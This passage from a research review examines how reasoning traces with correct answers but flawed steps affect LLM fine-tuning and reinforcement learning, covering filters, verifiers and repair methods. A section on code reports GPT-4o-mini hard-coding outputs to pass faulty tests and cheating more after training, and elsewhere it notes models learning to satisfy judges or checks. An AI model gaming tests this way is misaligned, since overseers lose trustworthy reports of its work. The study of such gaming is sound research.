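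*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another result that people could easily read as evidence that flaws are harmless. Its method teaches reasoning models to write less. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a model once on 1,000 of its own traces, shortened where possible, and once on only the 421 with right answers. The model scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another competition, after training on the full set, but 43.3% and 33.3% after training on the filtered set. They conclude that models still learn useful habits from wrong-answer traces, such as breaking a problem down and correcting their own mistakes.

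That may be true, but each test has only 30 problems, so the gaps are two problems and six. The full set was also more than twice as large as the filtered one, and filtering had removed many of the long traces on difficult problems. The model scored 73.3% on AIME 2025 before fine-tuning, and both kinds of fine-tuning lowered that score, one by more than the other. As in the Gemma experiment, the extra traces had wrong answers, and nobody checked the steps of the other 421.

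### Corrupted traces with right answers

A more relevant test keeps the right answer and corrupts only the trace. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did this with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, where a program can check every step. They produced the traces with A\*, a standard search algorithm that always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A trace lists the cells that A\* considers, with their costs, and the answer is a path through the maze. The team trained small models from scratch on half a million mazes. Some models saw the correct traces. Others saw traces shuffled among the mazes, so that each maze came with its own correct path and a record of a search through a different maze.

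On mazes without loops, a model trained on paths alone found a legal path 10.0% of the time. Adding correct traces to the training data raised this to 79.9%, and adding shuffled traces instead raised it to 83.3%. On mazes with randomly placed walls, the model trained on correct traces scored 56.2% and the one trained on shuffled traces scored 89.1%. The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace.

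Writing a trace helped the models a great deal, but the trace did not have to be about the right maze. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness, and their tests on partly shuffled sets of 50,000 mazes offer some evidence for this. Accuracy fell when they shuffled a small share of the traces, then recovered as that share approached 100%. Perhaps a model can learn to ignore traces that are always irrelevant but is misled when only some of them are.

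Outcome filtering produces a mixed set in which most solutions are valid, so the fall in accuracy is more relevant to it than the recovery. However, a naturally flawed solution usually addresses the right problem and goes wrong at only a few steps, whereas shuffling is a much cruder kind of damage.

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran a similar experiment with language models pretrained on ordinary text, using three sets of questions about short passages. Each training trace named the type of question, then quoted the facts needed to answer it. For the corrupted version, the researchers put a wrong type and wrong facts in the trace but kept the right answer.

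| Questions and model | Right answers, correct traces | Right answers, wrong traces | Right question type, correct traces | Right question type, wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 52.9% | 63.9% | 47.1% | 20.4% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6% | 45.6% | 39.1% | 18.8% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 79.3% | 60.0% | 21.6% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3% | 20.3% | 60.4% | 6.9% |
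| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.7% | 28.9% | 59.9% | 20.0% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 94.4% | 95.2% | 60.6% | 17.8% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 94.4% | 86.2% | 61.7% | 3.5% |

Training on wrong traces raised answer accuracy in three of the seven comparisons and lowered it in four. It made the models much worse at naming the question type in all seven. They also got worse at quoting the right facts on CoTemp and bAbI, but better on MARCO.

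In one CoTemp question, the passage lists a man's jobs and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. After training on wrong traces, the smaller Llama model quoted the line about his time at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, but correctly answered that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia. Nothing in the trace supports that answer, yet an evaluation that checks only answers would count it as a success.

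These questions hardly needed written steps. In five of the seven comparisons, training on questions and answers alone gave better accuracy than training on correct traces. If the trace contributes nothing to the answer, corrupting it can't reduce accuracy much, so the result may not carry over to long derivations. Bhambri and colleagues restrict their findings to this type of question. This explanation fits the mazes less well because traces helped so much there, but the maze models were tiny and had been trained on nothing else.

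Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used more realistic training data. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics traces that other versions of the model had written at successive stages of reinforcement learning, with separate runs for traces that a judge model had passed and those it had failed. In both groups, traces from later stages generally gave better accuracy on new problems. A model can evidently learn quite a lot from a trace that contains an error, and how much it learns depends on the quality of the rest of the trace.

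### The flawed share during reinforcement learning

Unlike fine-tuning, where the set of flawed solutions is fixed in advance, reinforcement learning has the model keep writing new ones. Ding and colleagues studied what happens to these solutions before designing their own remedy. They estimated the flawed share at 20% to 40% in three existing models, then grouped problems by how often a model solved them, as a rough proxy for stages of learning. The flawed share was highest on problems the model seldom solved, which suggests that it should fall as a model improves.

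When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with an answer-only reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct solutions with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. The model therefore produced more flawed correct solutions as its accuracy improved. If accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, for example, valid solutions would go from 14% of attempts to 42%, and flawed correct ones from 6% to 18%.

Ding and colleagues blame the reward, which treats flawed and valid solutions alike. Another possible explanation is that the model starts to solve harder problems as it improves. Flaws are more common on those problems, so new flaws could replace the ones it has stopped making on easier problems. Separating the two explanations would require tracking the same problems through training.

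The team also tried giving flawed correct solutions the same score as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first than it did with ordinary training, but later did clearly better on AIME 2024. They conclude that flawed solutions help early in training but hold the model back later.

GRPO's arithmetic explains the early benefit. If all eight attempts at a problem get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If only one attempt reaches the right answer, and does so by a flawed route, scoring it as wrong makes all eight rewards equal. Scoring it as right lets the model learn from it, including any good steps it contains. Once the model can also write valid solutions to the problem, the flawed one is no longer needed and competes with them.

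The later harm matters more to a developer who cares only about answers, because it means training on flawed solutions eventually lowers accuracy too. But this finding comes from a preliminary trial on a 30-problem test.

### Why answer-only rewards can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues are more optimistic about answer-only rewards. They compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems with DAPO, a version of GRPO. On Pass@K, the original model caught up with the trained one given enough attempts, a pattern some earlier researchers had taken as a sign that the training adds no new ability and only makes existing solutions easier to find. But on CoT-Pass@K, which also requires valid reasoning, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts.

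The difference was much smaller on two easier sets. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the training produced no improvement. The judge was an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the team checked some of its verdicts by hand. They acknowledge that the trained model may have learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors.

They support the result with a theorem. Let p be the share of attempts with valid reasoning, α the chance that valid reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for invalid reasoning. The main assumption, which they call the Logic Prior, is that α is greater than β. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is

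μ = pα + (1 − p)β

In a large group of attempts whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantages are then

valid reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

invalid reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

The first is positive and the second negative, so training makes valid reasoning more common even though the reward depends only on the answer. The theorem also requires that some attempts succeed and some fail, since otherwise σ is zero.

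Suppose 30% of attempts have valid reasoning. Valid reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and invalid reasoning 20% of the time. Then μ is 0.41, and the average advantage is about +1.0 for valid reasoning and −0.4 for invalid reasoning.

But the average for invalid reasoning is negative only because it includes the attempts that reached a wrong answer. In this example, 34% of the right answers come from invalid reasoning, and each of these flawed correct solutions gets an advantage of +1.2, the same as a valid solution with the right answer.

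By the same arithmetic, a flawed method that reaches the right answer a share s of the time has an average advantage of (s − μ)/σ, which is positive whenever s is greater than μ. Training therefore discourages wild guesses but encourages any shortcut that works more often than the model's average attempt. As the model improves, μ rises and training starts to discourage weaker shortcuts, but it never discourages a memorised answer that is always right. The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but it gives no reason to expect the flawed share to fall to zero.

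In the team's own training run, flawed reasoning persisted even on questions that the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. The share of those correct answers with valid reasoning rose during training, but its median was still only about 0.7 after 400 steps. Training that rewards only the final answer can't improve the reasoning on such questions any further, because when every attempt is right, every advantage is zero.

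This agrees well with Ding and colleagues' flawed share of about 30%, although Wen and colleagues saw improvement during training and Ding and colleagues saw none. The teams used different models and judges, which could explain the difference. Wen and colleagues' focus on questions the model came to master may also have contributed, because newly solved hard problems could not hide an improvement on the rest.

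Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the Logic Prior can fail, for instance when a model has learned false facts or biases that happen to lead to right answers. The maze study may include such a case. After training two models on correct traces, Valmeekam and colleagues trained them further with GRPO and tested each on the type of maze it had learned from. The verified accuracy in the last column is the product of the two rates they report.

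| Mazes | Right paths | Valid traces among right paths | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | 79.9% to 89.6% | 97.1% to 98.2% | 77.6% to 88.0% |
| Randomly placed walls | 56.2% to 89.1% | 81.1% to 43.4% | 45.6% to 38.7% |

On mazes without loops, GRPO improved both the paths and the traces. On the other mazes, the model found far more correct paths, but its verified accuracy fell by about seven points. No judge model was involved, so a judge's mistakes can't explain the fall.

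A likely reason is that valid traces helped little on the mazes with random walls, where the model trained on shuffled traces had done much better than the one trained on correct traces. The theorem doesn't apply when valid reasoning is no more likely than invalid reasoning to produce the right answer. Valid reasoning is more likely to help a language model trained on a lot of sound mathematics, which is the kind of model the Logic Prior is meant for. Still, the maze results show that rewarding only the answer can make the steps worse while the answers get better.

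### Short correct attempts on hard problems

A right answer may also be only loosely connected to the reasoning before it. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2026) measured this with two 30-billion-parameter models, an NVIDIA model and a Qwen model. The researchers took rollouts with right answers, kept the first 90% of each thinking trace, and had the model generate several new endings from that point. If the first 90% had settled the answer, the new endings should nearly always reach it too.

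When the original answer was right, only about 74% of the new endings for short rollouts on hard problems were also right. Longer rollouts were more reliable. When the original answer was wrong, a substantial fraction of the new endings were right, so some failed attempts had been on the right track.

The 74% does not mean that 26% of the solutions were flawed, because a valid solution may have its decisive step in the last tenth, and a model can make a mistake after a sound start. The team did not check the steps. But the finding does show where an answer-only reward is least trustworthy, and GRPO gives its largest advantages to rare successes on hard problems. Developers who also reward brevity to save computing costs make this worse by favouring the short attempts.

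Qian and colleagues tested whether unreliable rewards were lowering accuracy by replacing each rollout's reward with the average result of eight new endings. A lucky guess then gets a low reward, because most of its new endings fail.

| Model and test | Ordinary GRPO | With averaged rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, AIME 2025 | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, AIME 2026 | 91.5% | 95.4% |
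| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2026 | 89.0% | 90.0% |

The models also usually reached their best accuracy in fewer training steps. Ordinary GRPO with eight times as many rollouts did worse than the new method on all four tests, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from giving less credit to lucky right answers. The method also gives credit to promising attempts that end in a wrong answer, and replaces some of them with versions that end correctly. Separate runs with only one of these changes would show how much each contributes. The result fits Ding and colleagues' view that rewarding unsupported right answers eventually lowers accuracy, but it is not independent proof.

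### Honest code with reasoning about cheating

An experiment on code found that training on only good outcomes can make bad outcomes more common. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with a few tests, at least one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to cheat by deliberately writing code that returned the wrong value for a particular input. The researchers urged it to pass the tests even if that meant cheating, and it cheated in 28% of its attempts.

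The researchers then sampled ten attempts per problem and kept only honest ones. They used a judge model to remove any remaining cheats, then checked the data by hand and found two or three the judge had missed. They fine-tuned the model on the 146 examples left, with the instruction deleted so that the model seemed to have reasoned that way unprompted.

The fine-tuned model cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, cheating fell, as one would expect from training on honest code.

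The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the code. The model mentioned the tests in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it noticed that a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, and considered adding a special case for it, but wrote the correct function.

These are not flawed correct solutions in the strict sense, because a step that considers cheating and decides against it is not logically invalid. But supervised fine-tuning reinforces such a step just as it would an invalid one, even if the step contributed nothing to the final code.

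The same 146 examples also made GPT-4o cheat more, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before this training, cheated less. If a model already considers cheating, the honest code in the examples probably affects it more than the extra talk of tests does. Even so, every model cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

A model can sometimes pick up habits from text written by a copy of itself, through statistical patterns that a reader would not notice. Such patterns usually don't carry over to a different model, so the results from the other models suggest that these patterns aren't the whole cause here.

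The researchers did not train a model on the code without the reasoning. If cheating still rose in that experiment, something in the honest code would have to be the cause. If it did not, the cause would probably be the reasoning, and a developer could reduce the harm by keeping the code and removing or rewriting the reasoning traces.

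## Removing flawed solutions from the training data

Process filtering checks the steps of each solution as well as the final answer, whereas outcome filtering checks only the answer. The developer discards solutions that fail and fine-tunes the model on the rest as usual. Judge models can check the steps, though they have the blind spots described earlier. Researchers have also tried recomputing the arithmetic, sampling new endings from partway through a solution, and translating the steps into formal logic.

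Filtering out flawed solutions also makes the training set smaller and changes its mix of problems, so a rise in accuracy after filtering doesn't by itself show that the flawed reasoning had been lowering accuracy.

### Recomputing the arithmetic

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, added a step check to a loop like STaR's and called the result Verified Self-Improvement. In each of five rounds, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes eight solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. A rule selects solutions, and fine-tuning on them produces the model for the next round. Under the full rule, a solution has to meet four conditions:

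- The final answer matches the known one.
- At least 80% of the equations that a program can find in the text are true when an algebra library recomputes them.
- No named quantity changes by more than half between two successive mentions that are more than two steps apart.
- Counts of people or objects are whole numbers and not negative.

Zhang gives the example of a solution that contains 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends at the right answer, 45. Outcome filtering keeps it, and the model learns to write the false equation. The second condition is meant to prevent this, but its success depends on how many other equations the solution contains. A solution fails if one of its four equations is false (75% true) but passes if one of five is false (80% true). A solution with no equations that the program can read passes this check automatically.

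The conditions can also reject valid work. The program allows a difference of a millionth, so it would count 10 ÷ 3 = 3.33 as false. A story that starts with "there are 20 apples" and reaches "there are 8 apples" four steps later would break the third condition even if someone had eaten the other 12. In the first round, the full rule rejected 34% of the solutions with right answers. Zhang calls these lucky guesses, but some were probably sound. A hand audit of 100 rejected solutions found false rejection rates of 1.8% to 3.5%, depending on how the model had been trained. The base for these percentages is unclear, since 100 solutions can only give whole numbers.

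Zhang compared the full rule with three looser ones. The model started at 80.5% on the test problems.

| Rule for keeping a solution | Kept in round 1 | Accuracy after round 1 | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 7,473 | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Agrees with the most common answer | 47,561 | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Right answer | 46,836 | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
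| Right answer and step checks | 30,983 | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

After one round of fine-tuning, checking only the answer worked slightly better than checking the steps. Checking the steps worked better in later rounds, which fits Zhang's explanation that small errors compound when a model keeps training on its own output. A developer who fine-tunes only once might therefore see no benefit from checking the steps.

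The step-checked set was a third smaller than the answer-checked one, so lack of data can't explain why results from answer checking levelled off. But a smaller set also means fewer weight updates per round, and repeatedly training a model on its own text can harm it. Zhang could have separated the effect of removing flawed solutions from the effect of training less by also training on a random two-thirds of the right-answer solutions.

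The written steps seemed to improve as well. Among right-answer solutions, the share that failed the arithmetic check fell from 15.9% in the first round to 9.1% in the fifth. With answer checking alone, it was still 15.3%. But these are the same checks that selected the training data, so the model may have learned to write solutions that pass them. By the fifth round, its solutions contained 5.8 readable equations on average, compared with 4.4 with answer checking alone. A solution with five or more equations can include a false one and still pass, so part of the improvement may come from the threshold. Zhang did not have people grade the reasoning of the trained models.

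### Scoring a trace by its continuations

Recomputation can't detect a correct calculation of the wrong quantity. In one problem from MetaMathQA, a large set of mathematics problems with model-written solutions, a man takes two antacids that weigh 2 grams each and are 5% zinc, and x smaller ones that weigh 1 gram each and are 15% zinc. Together they contain 650 milligrams of zinc. The solution in the dataset counts the zinc in only one of the large antacids and gets x ≈ 3.67. It then rounds down to 3 because nobody takes a fraction of an antacid, although counting both large antacids gives exactly 3.

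*EntroCoT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate a three-stage filter. The filter measures whether each part of a trace makes a right answer more likely, without inspecting the steps directly.

The first stage decides where to cut the trace. The large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reads it and, at each position, assigns a probability p(v) to every possible next token v. The entropy at that position is

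H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Token entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token and grows as the model becomes less sure. Li and colleagues assume that high-entropy tokens mark points where the reasoning could go several ways. They divide the trace into five segments by cutting at some of these tokens, spread out along its length.

In the second stage, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model receives the problem and the first segment, and writes eight continuations. It repeats this with the first two, three and four segments. The score of each prefix (the trace up to a cut) is the share of its continuations that reach the right answer. Li and colleagues leave out the fifth segment because it may contain the answer.

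The last stage keeps the trace only if the score never falls from one prefix to the next. For example, it would reject a trace with prefix scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, because the third part made a right answer less likely, which suggests a mistake there. In the antacid problem, a model that continues from the wrong zinc total will often arrive at 3.67 and may not round it down, so the score should drop after the error.

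### Noise in the prefix scores

Eight continuations give only a rough score. If the true chance of a right answer is p, the standard error of a score from n continuations is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With n = 8, the standard error is about 0.18 when p is 0.5. The standard error of the difference between scores near 0.5 and 0.4 is about 0.25, more than twice the apparent fall of 0.1. Scores from eight continuations can also only change in steps of 0.125, so the closest possible version of the example is two, four and three successes out of eight, and the result of a single continuation decides whether the trace stays.

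If the second and third prefixes are equally good, each with a true chance of 0.5, the measured score will still fall 40% of the time, and the filter will wrongly reject the trace. If the true chance drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the filter will miss the drop 44% of the time. The filter therefore barely distinguishes a small drop from none, although it would nearly always detect a drop from 0.9 to 0.2.

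Measurements on other models suggest that small changes are common. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated the same kind of score for three reasoning models in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*. With 16 continuations from each prefix, they could distinguish only 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes between neighbouring prefixes from noise. In one trace, the chance of success fell from 0.89 to 0.19, but no single change was large enough to distinguish from noise. The average change was about −0.05, and detecting a change that small would take roughly 1,600 continuations per prefix.

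EntroCoT's segments are each about a fifth of a trace, so the score may change more from one to the next. Even so, comparing each score with the starting score would probably be more reliable than comparing neighbouring scores. Xiong and colleagues do this in a system that rejects bad steps while a model is writing. They label a step as bad only when the total fall in score is statistically clear, and leave uncertain steps unlabelled.

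Generating more continuations would take a lot of compute. EntroCoT already needs 32 per trace, which comes to more than 27 million for the larger of the two datasets that Li and colleagues filtered.

### What the continuation filter improved

That larger dataset was NuminaMath-CoT. The filter kept 480,000 of its 859,000 examples, and 344,000 of the 395,000 in MetaMathQA. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the unfiltered and filtered versions of each dataset, and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics tests. They also repeated the filtering with random cut points.

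| Dataset and model | All traces | Filtered | Filtered with random cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.48% | 35.19% | 33.13% |
| NuminaMath, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.88% | 46.05% | 40.67% |
| MetaMathQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 25.94% | 28.25% | 24.62% |
| MetaMathQA, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.18% | 27.58% | 25.33% |

On NuminaMath, the Llama model gained 2.71 points and the Qwen model gained 5.17. Much of the Qwen model's gain came from one small test, AMC23, where its score rose from 32.5% to 45.5%. Its average gain on the other five tests was 3.6 points. The Llama model improved on five of the six tests and got slightly worse on MathOdyssey.

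The random-cut version also discarded a large part of each dataset, but accuracy either barely changed or fell, so training on less data is not enough to produce the gain. Scoring prefixes is not enough either, since the whole benefit depended on where the cuts were made.

Li and colleagues explain that a random cut can leave a prefix that begins with a false claim and ends with sound work. The model continues from the sound part and reaches the right answer, so the score doesn't fall and the flawed trace stays in. This is a problem for the whole approach, because a prefix can raise the chance of a right answer without being valid. A miracle step is the clearest case, since almost every continuation will use the correct value once the trace has stated it. If the miracle step comes in the fifth segment, the filter never scores it.

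The filter will also remove some good solutions. A valid but unusual method may confuse a small model that is asked to continue it, which lowers the solution's score.

The gain may also have little to do with reasoning. Some problems in large collections have wrong reference answers. Continuations will rarely match these answers, so the filter will tend to remove the problems. Since the unfiltered comparison set still contains them, part of the improvement may come from training on fewer wrong reference answers.

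Li and colleagues measured only answer accuracy. They conclude that the filter leads to models that "reason correctly", but they did not check the trained models' steps, so the experiment does not show whether they do.

### Filters that use formal logic

A logic filter tests validity more directly. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each step of a trace into a logical formula. The Z3 solver then checks whether the formula follows from what the trace has already established. If it doesn't, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense, and the solver checks again. A trace fails if any step contradicts earlier ones, lacks support or can't be translated.

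In their example, a child qualifies for a benefit if under 21 and living with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent. The step "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" passes once the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. If the step had been "Charlie is at most 15 in 2023", the trace would still have reached the right answer, that Charlie qualifies, but the solver would have found a contradiction.

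Few traces pass verification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 80.0% of tax-law questions correctly, but only 13.2% of its attempts were both correct and verified. On biomedical questions (BioASQ), the figures were 81.4% and 21.3%. On ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, they were 75.8% and 42.5%. These gaps don't measure the share of flawed traces, because a sound step can fail verification if the translation goes wrong or the system can't find the premise behind it.

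Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on Claude's traces, once on a random selection and once on traces that had passed. Finally, they continued training the second model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each pair contained a trace that had passed and one that had failed.

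| Training | BioASQ answers right | BioASQ traces passing | ProofWriter answers right | ProofWriter traces passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 22.8% | 47.5% | 21.8% |
| Random traces | 78.5% | 22.9% | 47.3% | 24.6% |
| Traces that passed | 79.7% | 22.9% | 51.1% | 23.2% |
| Traces that passed, then DPO | 79.4% | 26.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% |

Training on filtered traces raised accuracy, but the model's own traces passed no more often than after training on random traces. The pass rate rose clearly only when training also showed the model what a failing trace looks like. This suggests that imitating good examples may be a weak way to teach a model to avoid bad steps.

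As Feng and colleagues acknowledge, the randomly selected traces included more wrong answers than the traces that passed verification. The gain in accuracy may therefore come mostly from having more right answers in the training data. To isolate the effect of flawed solutions that reach the right answer, the researchers would have had to compare verified traces with unverified ones that also had the right answer.

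### Choosing the best of several responses

In *LogicReward*, Xu, Fei and colleagues (2025) rank responses instead of rejecting them. For each of about 6,000 questions, they collect eight responses and score every step on whether its premises match the question and whether a theorem prover, Isabelle, accepts the inference. They average the step scores and give the final answer equal weight. They then fine-tune on the best response and pair it with the worst for DPO.

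Much of this scoring was done without Isabelle, because only 39.5% of the translations were grammatical enough for the prover to read, even after a language model had spelled out unstated assumptions. When a translation failed, the score was based instead on the model's confidence in the words it had generated. Xu and colleagues raised the success rate to 72.6% by revising some of the responses that the prover had rejected.

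The team trained the same Llama model on data chosen by different scorers. They reported an average accuracy of 71.4% with their own scorer and 66.0% with the next best, a process reward model. But the eight test scores they list average 68.9% and 67.3%, so the advantage may be closer to 1.5 points than to 5.4.

People also checked the reasoning, which most studies of filtering omit. Among 100 right answers from each model, the reasoning was sound in 68% for the model trained with LogicReward, 57% for Qwen3-8B and 43% for an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. This is the most direct evidence so far that better-selected data can improve reasoning steps, but it isn't strong. With samples of 100, chance could produce the 11-point gap between the LogicReward model and Qwen3-8B, and neither of the other models was trained on the same questions with solutions filtered by their answers.

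### Translation as the bottleneck

When a logic filter rejects many steps, it is hard to know whether they were all flawed. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in traces with right answers and 52.4% in traces with wrong ones. Some of those steps may have been sound but badly translated into formal logic. After training on traces with formally checked steps, a model solved 243 of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 163 after training on ordinary traces. But the model also learned to run formal checks while answering, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the filter.

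Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, used Lean to check solutions to model-written problems. The system could not produce a faithful formal version of about 30% of a sample of 2,000 problems, so their solutions were never tested. Feeding Lean's error messages back for up to five more attempts raised the share of runnable solutions from 60% to 87%. Training on the resulting 3,508 examples slightly improved most models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rose from 82.4% to 83.8% on GSM8K. The study compared each model with itself before this training, so the gains don't show whether the Lean check improved the data.

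Newer systems handle translation failures more carefully. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each written step with a formal one and, when Lean rejects a step, determines whether the error is in the mathematics or only in the syntax. It fixes syntax errors and runs the check again, then uses the results to train a verifier that works on ordinary prose.

*Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to solving problems, sending mathematical errors back to the solver and syntax errors to the proof writer. The system produced verified answers to every problem in three recent competition sets, so translation is now feasible for competition mathematics. Such a system still has two limitations as a filter. Lean verifies only the formal statement, so a language model has to judge whether that statement matches the original question. The system also uses the written solution as a plan for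 the proof, so a finished proof verifies the answer but not each written step.

### The loss of hard problems

Outcome filtering already favours easy problems, and checking the steps as well tilts the training set further towards them. Ding and colleagues found that flaws are most common on problems a model seldom solves. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 90% of its attempts at an easy problem and 10% at a hard one, and that 10% of the right answers are flawed on the easy problem and 60% on the hard one. From 100 attempts at each, outcome filtering keeps 90 solutions to the easy problem and 10 to the hard one, and removing the flawed solutions leaves 81 and 4.

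| Average result of eight attempts | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with the right answer | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Solutions that are also valid | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Chance that no right answer remains | Almost zero | 43% |
| Chance that no valid solution remains | Almost zero | 72% |

Outcome filtering leaves nine easy solutions for every hard one. A perfect process filter raises the ratio to about twenty to one and usually removes the hard problem from the data. Real filters can skew the data further, because longer solutions give a faulty check more chances to reject a sound step. Leang, Hong and colleagues warn that discarding a problem after one failed translation favours simple problems for the same reason.

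EntroCoT removes a trace if none of the small model's continuations of it reaches the right answer. This filters out traces that are bad throughout, but also good solutions to problems that the small model can't finish even when most of the work is done. The filtered data still produced some of its largest gains on competition problems, so losing those solutions evidently did not prevent improvement there. Using a stronger model to write the continuations might keep more of the good solutions.

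Another remedy is to make more attempts at the hard problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes making two attempts at every problem, ten more at those still unsolved, and a hundred more at any that remain. This restores hard problems to the training set, but it also gives the model more chances to reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. If a model reaches the answer by a flawed route 1% of the time and by a valid one 0.1% of the time, 112 attempts have a 68% chance of producing at least one flawed solution with the right answer and only an 11% chance of producing a valid one. Extra sampling therefore makes it more important to check the steps.

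A developer could separate the effects of quality, quantity and difficulty by also training on a control set, drawn at random from the solutions with right answers, that matches the filtered set's number of solutions per problem. Xu and colleagues' comparison of scorers comes closest to this control, because each scorer chose among responses to the same questions. Zhang's experiment would be easy to repeat with the control, since the model writes several solutions to each problem and the program already records which ones pass.

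## Adding repaired and newly written valid solutions

Filtering can only make a training set smaller, and it tends to remove the hard problems. A developer can instead keep the problem and supply better reasoning, by repairing an existing solution or having a model write a new one. The new steps need checking too. This approach also carries a risk that filtering doesn't, because the model that writes or edits a solution often has information that the student (the model being trained) won't have when it solves problems alone.

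### Filling in skipped steps

Many published solutions leave out steps that their writers thought obvious. In one problem, the solver must find how many throws of two eight-sided dice are needed to guarantee that a total repeats. The original solution gives the range of totals as 2 to 16 and the answer as 15 + 1 = 16 throws, but omits the step that there are 15 possible totals. Nothing in the solution is false, and most readers can supply the missing step.

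*Mind the Gap* (2025) reports how much such gaps matter in training. The researchers deleted random steps from the solutions in MetaMathQA, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B briefly on each version and tested it on GSM8K. The model got 67.6% right after training on the original solutions, 62.8% with one step missing from each, 60.4% with two missing and 39.8% with three missing. The scores varied considerably during training, especially with three steps missing, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the differences.

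To fill the gaps, the team trained a bridging model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to find each gap and write the missing steps. They made its 588,000 training examples from detailed model-written solutions, deleting one to three steps from most of them and leaving about a fifth intact. The model is given the problem and the whole incomplete solution, including the final answer. On held-out examples, 78% of the gaps it reported were real, and it found 78% of the real ones. A general model ten times larger, without this training, scored about 34% on both measures.

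The team ran the bridging model over two large datasets and fine-tuned two students on the results. On NuminaMath, average accuracy over six mathematics tests rose by 5.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.4 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On MetaMathQA, the gains were 1.4 and 3.4 points. Inserting steps at random places raised the Qwen student's accuracy by only 0.6 points on NuminaMath and 1.8 on MetaMathQA. Bridging outcome-filtered solutions from a 72-billion-parameter model also raised accuracy, from 60.4% to 61.8%.

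A further experiment casts some doubt on the size of these gains. The team removed one group of insertions at a time from the NuminaMath data and retrained the Qwen student. Its score fell by 3.4 points without the 906,000 insertions in the middle of solutions and by 3.0 points without the 31,000 at the end. The closing remarks are unlikely to help nearly as much as the middle steps, so chance differences between training runs probably explain part of the result. Such differences could also explain part of the original gains.

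Nobody checked the inserted steps before training. Afterwards, a process reward model scored 83.5% of the NuminaMath insertions at 0.9 or higher and 2.1% below 0.1. These scores suggest that most of the individual steps are sound, but such models are poor at detecting gaps between steps.

Bridging is also a risky treatment for a miracle step, because the bridging model learned from gaps that a valid step had once filled. Given a value with no derivation, it may invent a justification, which would make the flaw harder to detect. The researchers measured the students' answers, so it is unclear whether bridging made the written reasoning more valid.

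### Deleting text after the conclusion

Reasoning models often keep writing after they have established the answer, rechecking it, expressing doubt about it or starting on another method. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on this extra text harms a model.

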